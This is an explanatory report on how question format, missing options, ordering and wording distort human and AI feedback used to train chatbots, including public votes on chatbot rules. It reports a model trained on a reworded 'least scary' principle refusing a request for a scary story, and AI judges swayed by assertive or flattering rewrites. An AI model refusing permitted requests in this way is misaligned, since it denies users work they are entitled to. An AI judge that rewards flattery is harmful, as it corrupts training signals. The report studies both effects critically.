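In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) looked for similar disagreements in chatbot feedback, using 500 pairs of responses written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen online workers scored the 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen other workers saw the responses in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. Both groups received the same advice to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The researchers combined three people's answers for each item, then checked whether the higher-scoring response was also the one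 the second group chose.

| Separate scores and direct comparison | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both favoured the same response | 27.3% |
| Both produced a tie | 13.3% |
| Scores tied, but the comparison had a winner | 27.5% |
| Scores had a winner, but the comparison tied | 17.5% |
| They favoured opposite responses | 14.2% |

The two formats disagreed on about 59% of pairs, but this figure overstates the problem because most of the disagreements involved a tie in one of the formats. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

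The experiment can't show how much the format contributed to the mismatch between scores and choices, because different people gave each. Workers disagreed a good deal even within one format. In the comparisons, a fourth worker's answer matched the verdict of the other three only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie. Unrelated scores and choices would have matched on about 33% of pairs, given how often each format produced a tie or a win for each response. The actual rate was only 41%, which suggests that the answers contained a lot of noise.

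Another test by Bansal and colleagues also suggests that the scale itself is not the cause. They again collected scores from 1 to 7, but showed the two responses together. The winners differed from those under separate scoring on 58% of pairs, although the scale was the same. Seeing the responses side by side may have changed what people looked for, or the answers may have been unreliable. In one example, people comparing two responses preferred the more detailed one and found the other dull, while people who scored them separately marked the detailed one down for being dense.

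The format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, to produce much larger sets of scores and comparisons, and trained a reward model on each. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. The table shows how much this raised the share of cases in which people preferred Alpaca's response to an older OpenAI model's, compared with picking an Alpaca response at random.

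| Reward model trained on | Improvement when people compared responses | Improvement when people scored responses |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

A developer who evaluated the results with comparisons would have concluded that training on comparisons worked twice as well, while one who used scores would have found no real difference, since a gap of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance.

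### Ratings and rankings since 2023

Later work suggests that changing the rater matters more than changing the format. In Arnal, Denfir and colleagues' *EuroExec* (2026), business experts judged six AI models' answers to 413 questions about running a company in Europe. Two experts judged each set of six answers, and each expert scored every answer in the set from 1 to 5 on five qualities and also ranked the six.

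The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how well two rankings agreed. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. An expert's own scores and ranking agreed at 0.77, or about 88% of pairs in the same order if ties are ignored. Two different experts' rankings agreed at only 0.34, or about 67% of pairs. Much of the disagreement that Bansal and colleagues found may therefore have come from using different people. But an expert who has just scored six answers can rank them by looking at the scores, so 0.77 probably overstates how well the formats would agree if people used them weeks apart.

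Krosnick and Presser conclude that rankings take longer than ratings but often produce better survey data, because people who rate a list may give most items the same score with little thought. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* also found a modest advantage for comparing items. Individual rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when people compared items in pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored items separately.

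AI raters can judge less reliably when they compare two responses than when they score each one separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four language models judge pairs of chatbot responses, then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This changed the winner in about 35% of cases when the models compared the responses, but in only 9% when they scored them separately. In another test, the models judged only whether responses followed formatting instructions, and both responses in each pair followed all of them. The separate scores were tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but the models declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons.

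Scores were more stable, perhaps partly because they were too coarse to register small changes. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of AI models that judge speech, shows how coarse scores can hide a strong preference. One model gave the same whole-number score to both versions of about 85% of recordings, with and without added silence. When it compared the two versions directly, it favoured the one with added silence only about 7% of the time.

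A comparison therefore magnifies small differences, whether or not they matter. This helps when one medical answer gives the wrong dose, but harms the feedback when one answer merely sounds more confident. Tripathi and colleagues tested only AI raters. Hosking and colleagues found that human raters also miss errors in confident responses, but did not compare the two formats.

### How answers become a training signal

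Reward models usually learn from pairs with a winner, so a developer needs a rule for every other kind of answer. Ties are the most common problem, and dropping them makes a mild preference look stronger. Suppose 100 raters compare two replies about the wasps' nest. Forty prefer the spraying instructions, 20 prefer the advice to call a pest controller, and 40 call it a tie. If the developer drops the ties, the instructions win 67% of the remaining answers, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives them a reward 0.69 higher than the advice's. If the developer instead counts each tie as half a vote for each reply, the instructions win 60%, and their reward is 0.41 higher.

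Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to pick the better of two responses, then asked again with the order reversed, and recorded a tie if it picked a different response. The model was not allowed to answer "equal", so its choice depended on the order in the 47.1% of pairs recorded as ties. The researchers describe these ties as hedging, and they dropped them before training the reward model on comparisons.

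Some developers also drop weak preferences. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair was written with access to their personal details and the other without. They answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons. They chose the same response again in 74% of cases where they had first said "much better", but in only 59% where they had said "slightly better". The researchers then kept only the "much better" answers, which left 291 of 821 judgments.

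The evidence for that decision is thin. With only 46 comparisons of the first kind and 29 of the second, a gap of 15 points could easily be chance. Dropping the weak preferences also meant that the finished reward model was tested only on pairs with a clear favourite, where it predicted 72.8% of people's choices. Most of the original comparisons had been close.

Another approach keeps weak preferences and gives them less force. Meta did this in 2023 for its Llama 2 models by adding a margin, m, to the usual measure of error:

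error = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B − m))) )

Here r_A is the reward of the chosen response and r_B is the reward of the other. The margin is large for "much better" and small or zero for "slightly better". Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 0.5 higher. The error is then 0.47 without a margin, 0.61 with a margin of 1/3 for "slightly better", and 0.97 with a margin of 1 for "much better". Training therefore pushes the two scores further apart when the rater expresses a strong preference. It also gives more influence to raters who say "much better" easily, even if they feel no more strongly than others.

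A developer can also use a threshold to turn scores into pass or fail. In *EuroExec*, a model "solves" a question if its average score is at least 3 and it meets at least 60% of a checklist. GPT-5.5 met 58.4% of the checklist items on average and Claude Opus 4.8 met 51.5%, a gap of 7 points, but the gap in questions solved was 17 points (51.3% against 34.1%). Many answers were near the threshold, so a small difference in quality had a large effect on how many passed. Arnal and colleagues used this rule to evaluate models, but a developer could also use it to label responses for training.

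These rules can produce different preferences from the same scores. In the invented example below, three raters use a scale of 1 to 7 to score three replies about the wasps' nest. Reply A gives full instructions for spraying, B recommends a pest controller, and C gives brief instructions with a warning about allergies.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
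| Rater 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Average score | 4.67 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| Raters who gave 5 or more | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The developer then applies one of three rules and drops any ties.

| Rule | Preference pairs for training |
|---|---|
| The reply with the higher average wins | A beats B, A beats C |
| The reply that more raters scored higher wins | B beats A |
| The reply with more scores of 5 or above wins | C beats A, C beats B |

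Each rule selects a different reply. Averaging lets one enthusiastic rater outweigh two others. This is reasonable if Rater 1 likes reply A that much, but a mistake if Rater 1 gives a lot of sevens anyway. Counting raters ignores how strongly they feel. The threshold selects the reply that most raters find good enough.

### The Moral Machine and the missing option

If a question gives people no way to express an opinion, no conversion rule can recover that opinion from their answers. The best-known dispute about this concerns self-driving cars. For *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues built a website where visitors decided whom a car with failed brakes should spare. Each scenario had two possible outcomes, such as killing three elderly pedestrians or killing three passengers, one of them a boy. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the age, sex, fitness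 and social status of the people at risk. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. All else being equal, they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also leaned towards sparing women, fit people and people of high status.

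Visitors could not say that a car should ignore these characteristics. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of adding that option. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a questionnaire. One version offered two answers, such as killing men to save women or the reverse, and the other added a third, to treat the lives of men and women equally. With two options, 87.7% of people chose to save women, while 97.9% of those given the third option chose equal treatment.

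The two results are compatible. A forced choice shows which way people lean when they must pick an option, including people who think sex should be irrelevant. It would be a mistake to conclude from the 87.7% that people want cars to favour women.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the Moral Machine researchers argued that the third option was attractive partly because of its wording. The first two options contained the word "kill", while the third referred only to treating lives equally. An equally accurate wording would have been that the car should "indiscriminately kill" both groups. Bigman and Gray had already tried a less appealing version in a second study, of 843 Americans. It stated that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 points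 lower than in the first study.

This criticism is fair, although the second study used a different sample, so wording may not account for the whole drop. Equal treatment still had 92.6% support on sex, 88.8% on fitness and 84.7% on status. The clear exception was obeying the law, where 53.1% now wanted the car to spare law-abiding people over law-breakers.

Awad and colleagues also reported unpublished answers from 585,531 visitors to their site. After making their decisions, visitors could adjust a slider for each factor, with equal treatment in the middle. The most common position was equal treatment for sex, fitness and status, although for status this conflicted with the visitors' earlier choices. Most people still favoured the young, the larger group and pedestrians who were crossing legally.

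The sliders are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each one started at a position estimated from the person's forced choices. Eckman and colleagues note that survey respondents tend to leave pre-filled answers as they are. Nearly everyone moved at least one slider, but for some factors only about a third of people moved the slider. Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked only at people who had moved a given slider, though a starting point can influence even people who move away from it.

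The two teams' results differ less than their arguments. When people can choose equal treatment, most do so for sex, fitness and status. The results differ mainly on age. About 80% of participants in Bigman and Gray's first study chose equality, whereas most slider users favoured the young.

Even the third option was vague, because a car that treats a man and a woman equally must still hit one of them. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that it could choose at random, alternate between the two, or always stay on course. They offered each of these rules as the third option in dilemmas about age, sex and status. People mostly preferred to ignore personal characteristics, and their favourite way of doing so was to stay on course, although many researchers had suggested choosing at random.

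Feedback forms for chatbots can leave out options in the same way. If people can choose only whether the chatbot should answer or refuse the question about wasps, they can't ask it to check for allergies first. If a rater comparing two bad replies has no option to reject both, the reward model will record the less bad one as preferred. None of these experiments tested chatbot replies, so the size of the effect on chatbot feedback is unknown.

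### What comes first

The order of options can change answers even when the list is complete. According to Krosnick and Presser, people who read a list tend to favour the early options, while people who hear it read aloud tend to favour the last ones. Readers tend to think most about the first options, especially when they are satisficing, or settling for a good-enough answer.

In comparisons of two responses, a preference for the first position adds a constant b to the Bradley-Terry formula:

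P(A chosen when shown first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + b)))

Suppose A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's and the position effect b is 0.3. Raters then choose A 69% of the time when it comes first and 55% of the time when it comes second. If the developer randomises the order, the average is 62%, the same as without any position effect. If A always comes first, for example because the newer model's response is always on the left, the reward model will learn a gap of 0.8.

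Evidence of this effect in human comparisons is limited. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) analysed 27,734 comparisons in which the order was random. People chose the second response almost exactly half the time, so they had no overall position preference, although opposing individual preferences may have cancelled out. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, by contrast, every rater chose option A more than half the time, with shares from 52.8% to 70.0%. This would suggest a position effect if the placement was random, but otherwise the items in position A may have been better.

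The order of the items also matters. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment by Beck and others (2024) in which raters were less likely to label a tweet as hate speech or offensive language if it appeared later in the task. The design couldn't show why. Raters may have grown tired and stopped looking for problems, or there may have been a contrast effect, where a vicious tweet makes the ones after it look mild.

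Question order had a similar effect in Kern and colleagues' layout experiment when raters went through all their tweets twice, once for each label. Raters applied each label less often when its question came second, by 4.6 points for offensive language and 1.7 points for hate speech. For offensive language, the order made almost no difference when both questions followed each tweet. This is consistent with fatigue, since a second pass comes much later in the task.

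Randomising the order of items spreads such a decline evenly across them, but doesn't restore the labels that tired raters leave out. If 60% of tweets get a label early in the session and 50% late in it, the average in random order is about 55%, and a longer session would lower it further.

AI raters often strongly prefer the response in one position, but the preferred position varies. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI raters, showed the models each pair of responses in both orders. They picked the first response both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second both times in 4.2%. The effect was strongest when they judged relevance and weakest when they judged how natural the text sounded. The three models in *Automated Concept Discovery* favoured the second response instead, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over 60% of the time. A developer therefore can't correct one AI rater's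 bias with a figure measured on another, or assume that a rater has the same bias on every question.

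## Public surveys and votes on how AI should behave

Some developers also ask members of the public how a chatbot should behave. A paid rater's choice goes more or less directly into a dataset, but a public contribution is handled by several people before it affects a model. Organisers write the first examples or choose the prompts, and moderators delete some contributions and reword others. Researchers then combine the participants' votes and rewrite the result as a rule or a recommendation. Wording can change the outcome at each stage, and much of the rewriting happens after the participants have finished taking part.

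In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public involvement in technology, asked Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues then trained a model on the most popular rules, as they describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). They used Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model replaces human raters and compares responses using written principles. The Collective Intelligence Project also ran a separate exercise for OpenAI, which had agreed to consider and respond to the results, and reported what people said in *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). Participants in both exercises judged statements, while those in OpenAI's collective alignment survey of August 2025 judged chatbot responses.

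| | Collective Constitutional AI | All Our Ideas exercise | OpenAI's 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 US adults | 1,000 US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| What they judged | One proposed rule at a time | Two endings to the same sentence | Four responses to a prompt |
| Main answer | Agree, disagree, or pass/unsure | The better of the two | A ranking, with reasons |
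| What they could add | Their own rules | Their own endings | Their own criteria for each prompt |
| Outcome | 75 principles used in training | Six recommendations | Changes to the Model Spec |

### Seed statements and chosen prompts

Huang and colleagues started with 21 seed statements, which gave the first participants something to vote on. In pilots without seeds, people were often confused and proposed rules outside the project's scope. The researchers adapted seven of the seeds from Anthropic's existing constitution and wrote the others to cover a range of views.

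They think the seeds are unlikely to have made much difference, because the final pool held 275 statements and only early voters were especially likely to see the seeds. However, at least nine of the 21 seeds recognisably reappear among the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). One is a rule against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty. Most people would support that rule whoever had proposed it, so the overlap doesn't prove that the seeds changed the result.

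Seed statements may have a larger effect on how people phrase their own ideas. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add one, and by then they had read dozens that began "The AI should". Parmar and colleagues found that people who write test questions tend to copy the pattern of the samples they have seen, and participants may have done the same.

Letting people add statements solves a serious problem with fixed lists, which can leave out answers that many people would give. Salganik and Levy, who created the All Our Ideas website, describe a split-ballot experiment in *Wiki surveys* (2012) about what people value in a job. Almost everyone who saw five options chose one of them. When other respondents answered in their own words, nearly 60% gave an answer not among the five.

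In the All Our Ideas exercise, the organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, and participants wrote the other 44. The organisers chose topics that researchers could turn into tests of AI systems. Each statement was supposed to complete a sentence about making AI safe for the public, following the words "I want to make sure…"

That opening assumes that AI needs to be made safe. A person who thinks safeguards already go too far will struggle to finish the sentence, and the two lowest-scoring statements don't fit it grammatically. One was "Get rid of regulations and disclaimers on just let it run wild", and the other was that AI models should be free to speak as people are. Voters may have disliked these opinions, but they may also have been put off by endings that didn't make sense after the opening.

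OpenAI chose the topics itself, selecting prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the ideal response. Participants could write their own criteria for judging a response, but they had little chance to raise issues the prompts didn't touch on.

### What moderators remove and reword

Participants submitted 1,127 statements to Collective Constitutional AI, and moderators removed about three-quarters of them. Many of those removed were duplicates, nonsense or abuse. The moderators also removed clear opinions that they couldn't use in training, such as the view that an AI should report illegal activity. In the All Our Ideas exercise, the organisers rejected a statement that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL" because they couldn't act on it.

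Both decisions are defensible, since neither statement could have become a rule for a chatbot. But anyone who reads the published results as the public's view will overlook the people who object to the whole enterprise, just as the Moral Machine's forced choices hid the people who wanted cars to ignore personal characteristics.

Rewording participants' statements can matter as much as removing them. One participant in Collective Constitutional AI wrote "Never sexually harass". The moderators changed this to "The AI should never sexually harass users." The researchers later rewrote it as a principle to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users".

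The participant's words forbid harassing anyone. The moderators' version covers only users, so it doesn't apply when a user asks for help writing a crude message to a colleague. The final principle depends on how users would see a response, so a model could satisfy it with harassment that few users would recognise. Nobody involved seems to have intended these changes, and the researchers say they tried to alter statements as little as possible.

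### Agreeing with a rule or choosing between two

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI cast 38,252 votes on proposed rules by choosing "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". This format is open to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, and the instructions may have added to it. Participants read that the rules came from "people like you" and that the researchers wanted an AI in line with the public's values, so voting against a rule could have felt unhelpful.

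The votes put an upper limit on how common automatic agreement can have been. The researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups. For the least popular statement, the product of the two groups' shares of agreement was 0.04, so at least one group's share was 20% or lower. No more than about a fifth of that group can therefore have been agreeing with everything, and the real figure was probably much smaller.

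The "Pass / Unsure" option should have reduced non-attitudes, since it let people without an opinion say so. The researchers also accepted only participants who had recently both talked about generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. They assumed this would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. But their screening required more than having heard of ChatGPT, so it excluded people who seldom think about AI.

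All Our Ideas avoids acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, by asking participants to choose between two statements. Salganik and Levy point out that this prevents anyone from supporting every idea equally. Participants also can't easily manipulate the result, because the website decides which pairs they see. They can answer "I can't decide" instead of choosing a statement.

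People who vote by choosing between two statements can express only relative preferences. A statement's score is roughly its chance of beating another statement drawn at random from the pool, so scores must average about 50 out of 100 whether people are terrified of AI or hardly worried. A score also depends on which other statements are in the pool. Suppose a statement wins 40% of its contests against strong statements and 90% against weak ones. It scores 57 if two-thirds of the pool is strong, but 73 if two-thirds is weak, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

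People who choose between statements can still respond to the wording. One statement in the exercise said that AI models should not be "used to spread misinformation", and another said that they should not be "used for disinformation". The first ranked 8th out of 136 and the second 35th. Disinformation is deliberate, so if people had been responding to the difference in meaning, the second statement would probably have ranked higher. They may have favoured "misinformation" because it is the more familiar word. The gap could also be partly chance, because many statements in the middle of such a ranking have similar scores.

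A missing word makes another result hard to interpret. The report lists "The language model does just repeat what the person using it will agree with" among the five least popular endings, with a score of 37. The author presumably meant "does not just repeat". Voters rejected an AI that flatters its users if they saw the sentence as printed, but if the mistake is only in the report, they gave low priority to avoiding flattery.

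Salganik and Levy treat the sensitivity to phrasing partly as a benefit. New York's city government used their website in 2010 to collect ideas for a greener city, and the winning idea was to keep drinking water clean "by banning fracking in NYC's watershed". An official said the city would have written only "protect the watershed". The city learned something from the participant's wording about what people found persuasive. But nobody compared the two phrasings, so the result doesn't show how much of the support was for a fracking ban and how much was for clean water. Salganik and Levy left the consistency and validity of answers to future studies.

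Ranking four chatbot responses, as OpenAI's participants did, also gives people no statement to agree with. But it has the same problem as other single overall judgments, because a participant may rank a response first for its tone, its length or its position on abortion. OpenAI asked participants to explain their rankings in writing, which helps to separate these reasons. Participants also rated written criteria with plus and minus signs, and the CoVal examples showed that polarity can cause confusion in such ratings.

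All participants had to read English, though they could give their reasons in their native language. OpenAI therefore didn't have to translate the prompts and responses, and translation can introduce its own wording effects. But the requirement excluded everyone who doesn't read English, and many participants had to judge subtle differences in tone in a second language.

### From votes to a list of principles

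A simple majority vote would let a large group impose its rules on a smaller one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI as a kind of rule by the majority, but Huang and colleagues used a stricter standard, which they call group-aware consensus. For a statement s and two opinion groups,

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

Each P is the estimated probability that a random member of the group would vote "agree". A pass lowers it as much as a disagreement does. If everyone in the larger group (about 65% of the voters) and 60% of the smaller group support a rule, overall support is 86%, but the GAC is only 0.60.

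The researchers took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's own constitution. The last statement they took had a group-aware consensus (GAC) score of 0.723, which a statement reaches if 85% of each of the two groups agrees with it.

Acquiescence can raise a statement's GAC above such a cut-off. If 80% of each group really support a rule, its GAC is 0.64, the average for the whole pool. If another 6% of each group agree out of habit, the GAC rises to 0.74. This habit would change which rules qualified only if some statements attracted more automatic agreement than others, because the researchers decided how many ideas to include rather than setting a minimum score. If it raised support for every statement equally, the cut-off would rise too.

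A uniform habit would still make the public look more united than it is. Huang and colleagues measured division as

Polarisation = 1 − |share agreeing − share disagreeing|

The measure is 1 when opinion is evenly split and 0 when everyone votes the same way. The median was 0.25, and the researchers concluded that participants tended to agree about how chatbots should behave. If nobody passes, 0.25 means 87.5% agree and 12.5% disagree. A real split of 80 to 20 would produce the same figure if acquiescence added 7.5 points to agreement, which is close to the bias in Hill and Roberts's original data.

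Hill and Roberts's correction would need votes on a negated version of each rule. The nearest substitute is a pair of seed statements, one putting the common good above individual preferences and rights, and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. A person who agreed with both may have agreed out of habit. Huang and colleagues released the votes, so an analyst could count such people, but the test would be rough because "the common good" is vague enough that someone could sincerely accept both statements.

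Neither of those two statements got into the constitution, because the opinion groups disagreed about them. This suggests that the procedure favours vague statements, and that this effect is stronger than acquiescence. People have a reason to vote against a rule if they can see what would be sacrificed, but hardly anyone objects to a pleasant generality. The final 75 principles include choosing the response that has "the most good qualities", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "most acceptable". These passed a demanding test of consensus but give a model almost no guidance.

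The All Our Ideas results show the same pattern. The second-highest statement, with a score of 66, was that AI should have "sufficient regulations" to make it positive for society. The Collective Intelligence Project took this, together with the failure of the "run wild" statement, as evidence that people want regulation. But a statement that AI should be "regulated like nuclear weapons" scored only 35, third from the bottom. Voters can read "sufficient" as whatever amount of regulation they like, so the ranking shows that they rejected both extremes but gives little indication of how much regulation they want.

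All five of the highest-scoring statements in Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) came from participants. The paper concludes that the public expanded the experts' agenda instead of merely approving it, which is true of at least some statements. But one of the five was that AI "is used to help (not hurt) people", which mostly contributes wording that is hard to vote against, rather than a new concern.

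### From a statement to an instruction

Huang and colleagues collected rules in the form "The AI should…" because participants found it clearer. Constitutional AI uses instructions for comparing responses, so the researchers rewrote each rule to begin "Choose the response that…" For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

Rewording "The AI should not be scary" as "Choose the response that is least scary" turns a minimum standard into a comparison. Suppose responses are rated from 0 to 10 for how scary they are, and people would accept anything up to 5. A ghost story rated 3 and a refusal rated 0 both satisfy the original rule, but an AI model that applies the reworded one will always choose the refusal.

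One of the 75 principles is "Choose the response that is least scary". When the researchers asked the model trained on these principles for "a very scary story about death", it refused. A second model, trained the same way on Anthropic's constitution, wrote the story. The people who voted for the principle had seen no examples, and probably few of them wanted to stop users from getting scary stories on request.

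This is a single exchange, from prompts the researchers designed to bring out differences. The refusal also mentioned graphic violence, so the principle against condoning violent behaviour may have contributed. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such models follow individual principles.

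Rewriting a rule in positive terms can also change its meaning. Participants supported a statement that an AI should not lie. No principle in the final list mentions lying, and the statement apparently became "Choose the response that is as truthful as possible." A doctor who declines to guess how long a patient has to live isn't lying, but may not be giving the most truthful answer possible.

Before this step, the researchers had merged similar statements so that an idea would not gain influence just because many people had submitted it. They combined three separate statements into one principle, which is to choose the response that encourages the common good, inspires peaceful dialogue and helps communities flourish. Nobody voted on this combination, and if 90% of people agree with each of three statements, as few as 70% may agree with all three.

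Merging also discards information about how often an idea came up, which may indicate what people care about most. The researchers acknowledge that they gave all principles equal weight although some probably matter more. Because the merging was incomplete, at least seven of the 75 principles are still about truth or accuracy, which gives that idea extra influence.

The All Our Ideas exercise produced recommendations instead of rules, but its top statement went through a similar change. A participant wanted to make sure that people "understand fully what they are and how they work", and added that "Over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern." The statement contains two ideas, so a vote for it could be a vote for either. The organisers drew on it to recommend both explaining AI better to the public and developing tests for overreliance.

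The organisers had other evidence for the second recommendation. Six participants joined a discussion with OpenAI, and several described becoming dependent on chatbots. The organisers also asked them for reactions to the draft recommendations. The group was small and made up of volunteers, but the meeting gave some participants a chance to object to how the researchers had interpreted their votes.

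### What OpenAI's 80% measures

OpenAI compared its participants' rankings with those of a "Model Spec Ranker", an AI model that read the Model Spec and ranked the same four responses. OpenAI reports that participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time on average when the ranker was GPT-5 Thinking. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

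The 80% figure compares two sets of rankings. It doesn't measure public approval of the Spec, which no participant read for the survey. If the figure counts pairs of responses, guessing would produce 50%. Four responses make six pairs. Suppose one of the four is so bad that every participant and the ranker put it last. The three pairs that include it then match automatically, and the ranker needs to match people on only 60% of the other three to reach 80% overall. However, OpenAI designed three of the four responses to represent different realistic opinions, which should have made such bad responses less common.

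The choice of prompts also affects the figure. Suppose people agree with the ranker 90% of the time on prompts about honesty and 60% of the time on prompts about politics and sex. A survey with two honesty prompts for every one about politics and sex would report 80% agreement, while the reverse ratio would give 70%. OpenAI deliberately chose contested topics, so the figure can't be applied to chatbot use in general. Agreement on ordinary requests may well be higher than 80%.

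The ranker's interpretation of the Spec is another source of uncertainty. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which readers could apply differently. The company also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the ranker. The ranker could therefore have agreed with participants because it had learned what people like, even where the Spec offered little guidance. Asking the same model to rank the responses without the Spec would show how much of the 80% came from the Spec.

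The ranker's interpretation then affected which changes OpenAI considered. In one method, a reasoning model analyzed the disagreements, drafted new wording for the Spec and kept the drafts that brought the ranker's judgments closer to the participants'. A draft could succeed because it expressed what people wanted, or because its phrasing happened to strongly affect GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI notes that the results can change with the underlying model.

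In the other method, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. This worked better for subtle points. For example, the researcher inferred that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. Participants never saw the final proposals, which OpenAI concedes only they could have confirmed.

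LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises what happened to the main proposals. OpenAI clarified that its models may produce political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic. Despite substantial support, it declined to allow more political content tailored to particular people because of the risk that individuals would be targeted on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI deferred this change for more research and product development.

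The adopted clarification depends on the word "broad", but the participants who ranked responses were not asked what counts as a broad audience. A leaflet for pensioners in one town might or might not qualify. The Spec has also changed since the survey, so the 80% applies to the 2025 text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that revised how models should treat teenagers and handle false premises, among other things.

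### Concrete cases or general rules

In February 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed both model behaviour and proposed rules. For the August survey, it showed participants only cases, because it wanted their detailed reasoning about specific examples and did not want to make them read and comment on the whole Spec.

Asking about cases also helps because people can agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires. After using rules, Huang and colleagues said they could have shown participants examples of model behaviour to illustrate the effects of the abstract rules, and they suggest asking people to judge particular cases in future. A voter who had seen "least scary" applied to a request for a ghost story might have rejected the rule or proposed an exception.

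The main argument for rules is that a single case does not show the effects of a policy. Helping one user write a message to one undecided voter may seem harmless, but the same permission would let a campaign produce a different message for every voter in the country. OpenAI cites such wider effects as a reason for not simply following its participants on political content, and says the participants judged responses without weighing these trade-offs. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but it also means the company set aside a public preference partly because of what its own survey had left out. Participants asked about the policy and its risks might or might not have agreed with the company.

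A set of rankings is also compatible with many rules. Suppose most people prefer a chatbot's balanced summary of a tax proposal to a speech in favour of it. They may want chatbots to be neutral about politics in general, or only about taxes, or only when the user hasn't asked for a speech. Somebody has to choose among these rules, and participants can't easily see that choice. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that people can understand and debate the values in a written constitution more easily than those behind raters' individual choices.

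A developer can combine general principles with judgments about particular cases. In 2026, OpenAI compared the Model Spec to a legal system, in which a constitution supplies principles but courts still have to rule on particular cases. The Spec pairs many of its rules with short examples of good and bad responses. In one example, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. In the good response, the assistant starts on the plan, while in the bad one it first asks the user to justify the business ethically.

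A public survey could pair a proposed rule with several cases it would decide, including at least one where the result is uncomfortable. The choice of cases would then influence people's answers, much as wording does. For example, a rule that chatbots should help any legal business will look more attractive if the case shown is a bakery than if it is a tobacco company.

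## Which survey remedies work for AI feedback

Survey researchers have methods for finding wording effects before, during and after a survey. In 2024, Eckman and colleagues proposed that AI developers adopt several of them. Before a labelling task, developers would interview a few people about the draft question and run a small trial. During the task, they would show items in random order, insert some with known answers, record how long raters spend on each screen, and ask those who rush to slow down. Afterwards, they would weight the answers to match the population's characteristics and publish the full instrument.

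Labelling projects have since used some of these methods, and a few researchers have measured the results. Most of this work shows that the methods can detect problems, but there is much less evidence that they remove them.

### How raters differ from survey respondents

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to recommend a doctor whenever it gives medical advice. The company asks raters, "Does this reply give medical advice?" One reply tells a runner with a sore knee to rest and put ice on it. Some raters say yes, but others say no because they take "medical advice" to mean a diagnosis or a prescription.

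A survey respondent who misunderstands a term makes one mistake, but a rater who labels hundreds of replies repeats it whenever the term is relevant. The mistake then looks like a consistent standard, and a model trained on the labels can learn it.

Companies also train and pay their raters, so they can clarify a definition and have the same raters label items again, which survey organisations can seldom do. But pay also gives raters a reason to hide confusion. Harvey and colleagues describe research in which managers treated disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of raters. Widespread disagreement is more likely to come from ambiguous instructions or items that lack necessary information than from rater error. Raters who expect to go unpaid for disagreeing may start guessing what everyone else will answer.

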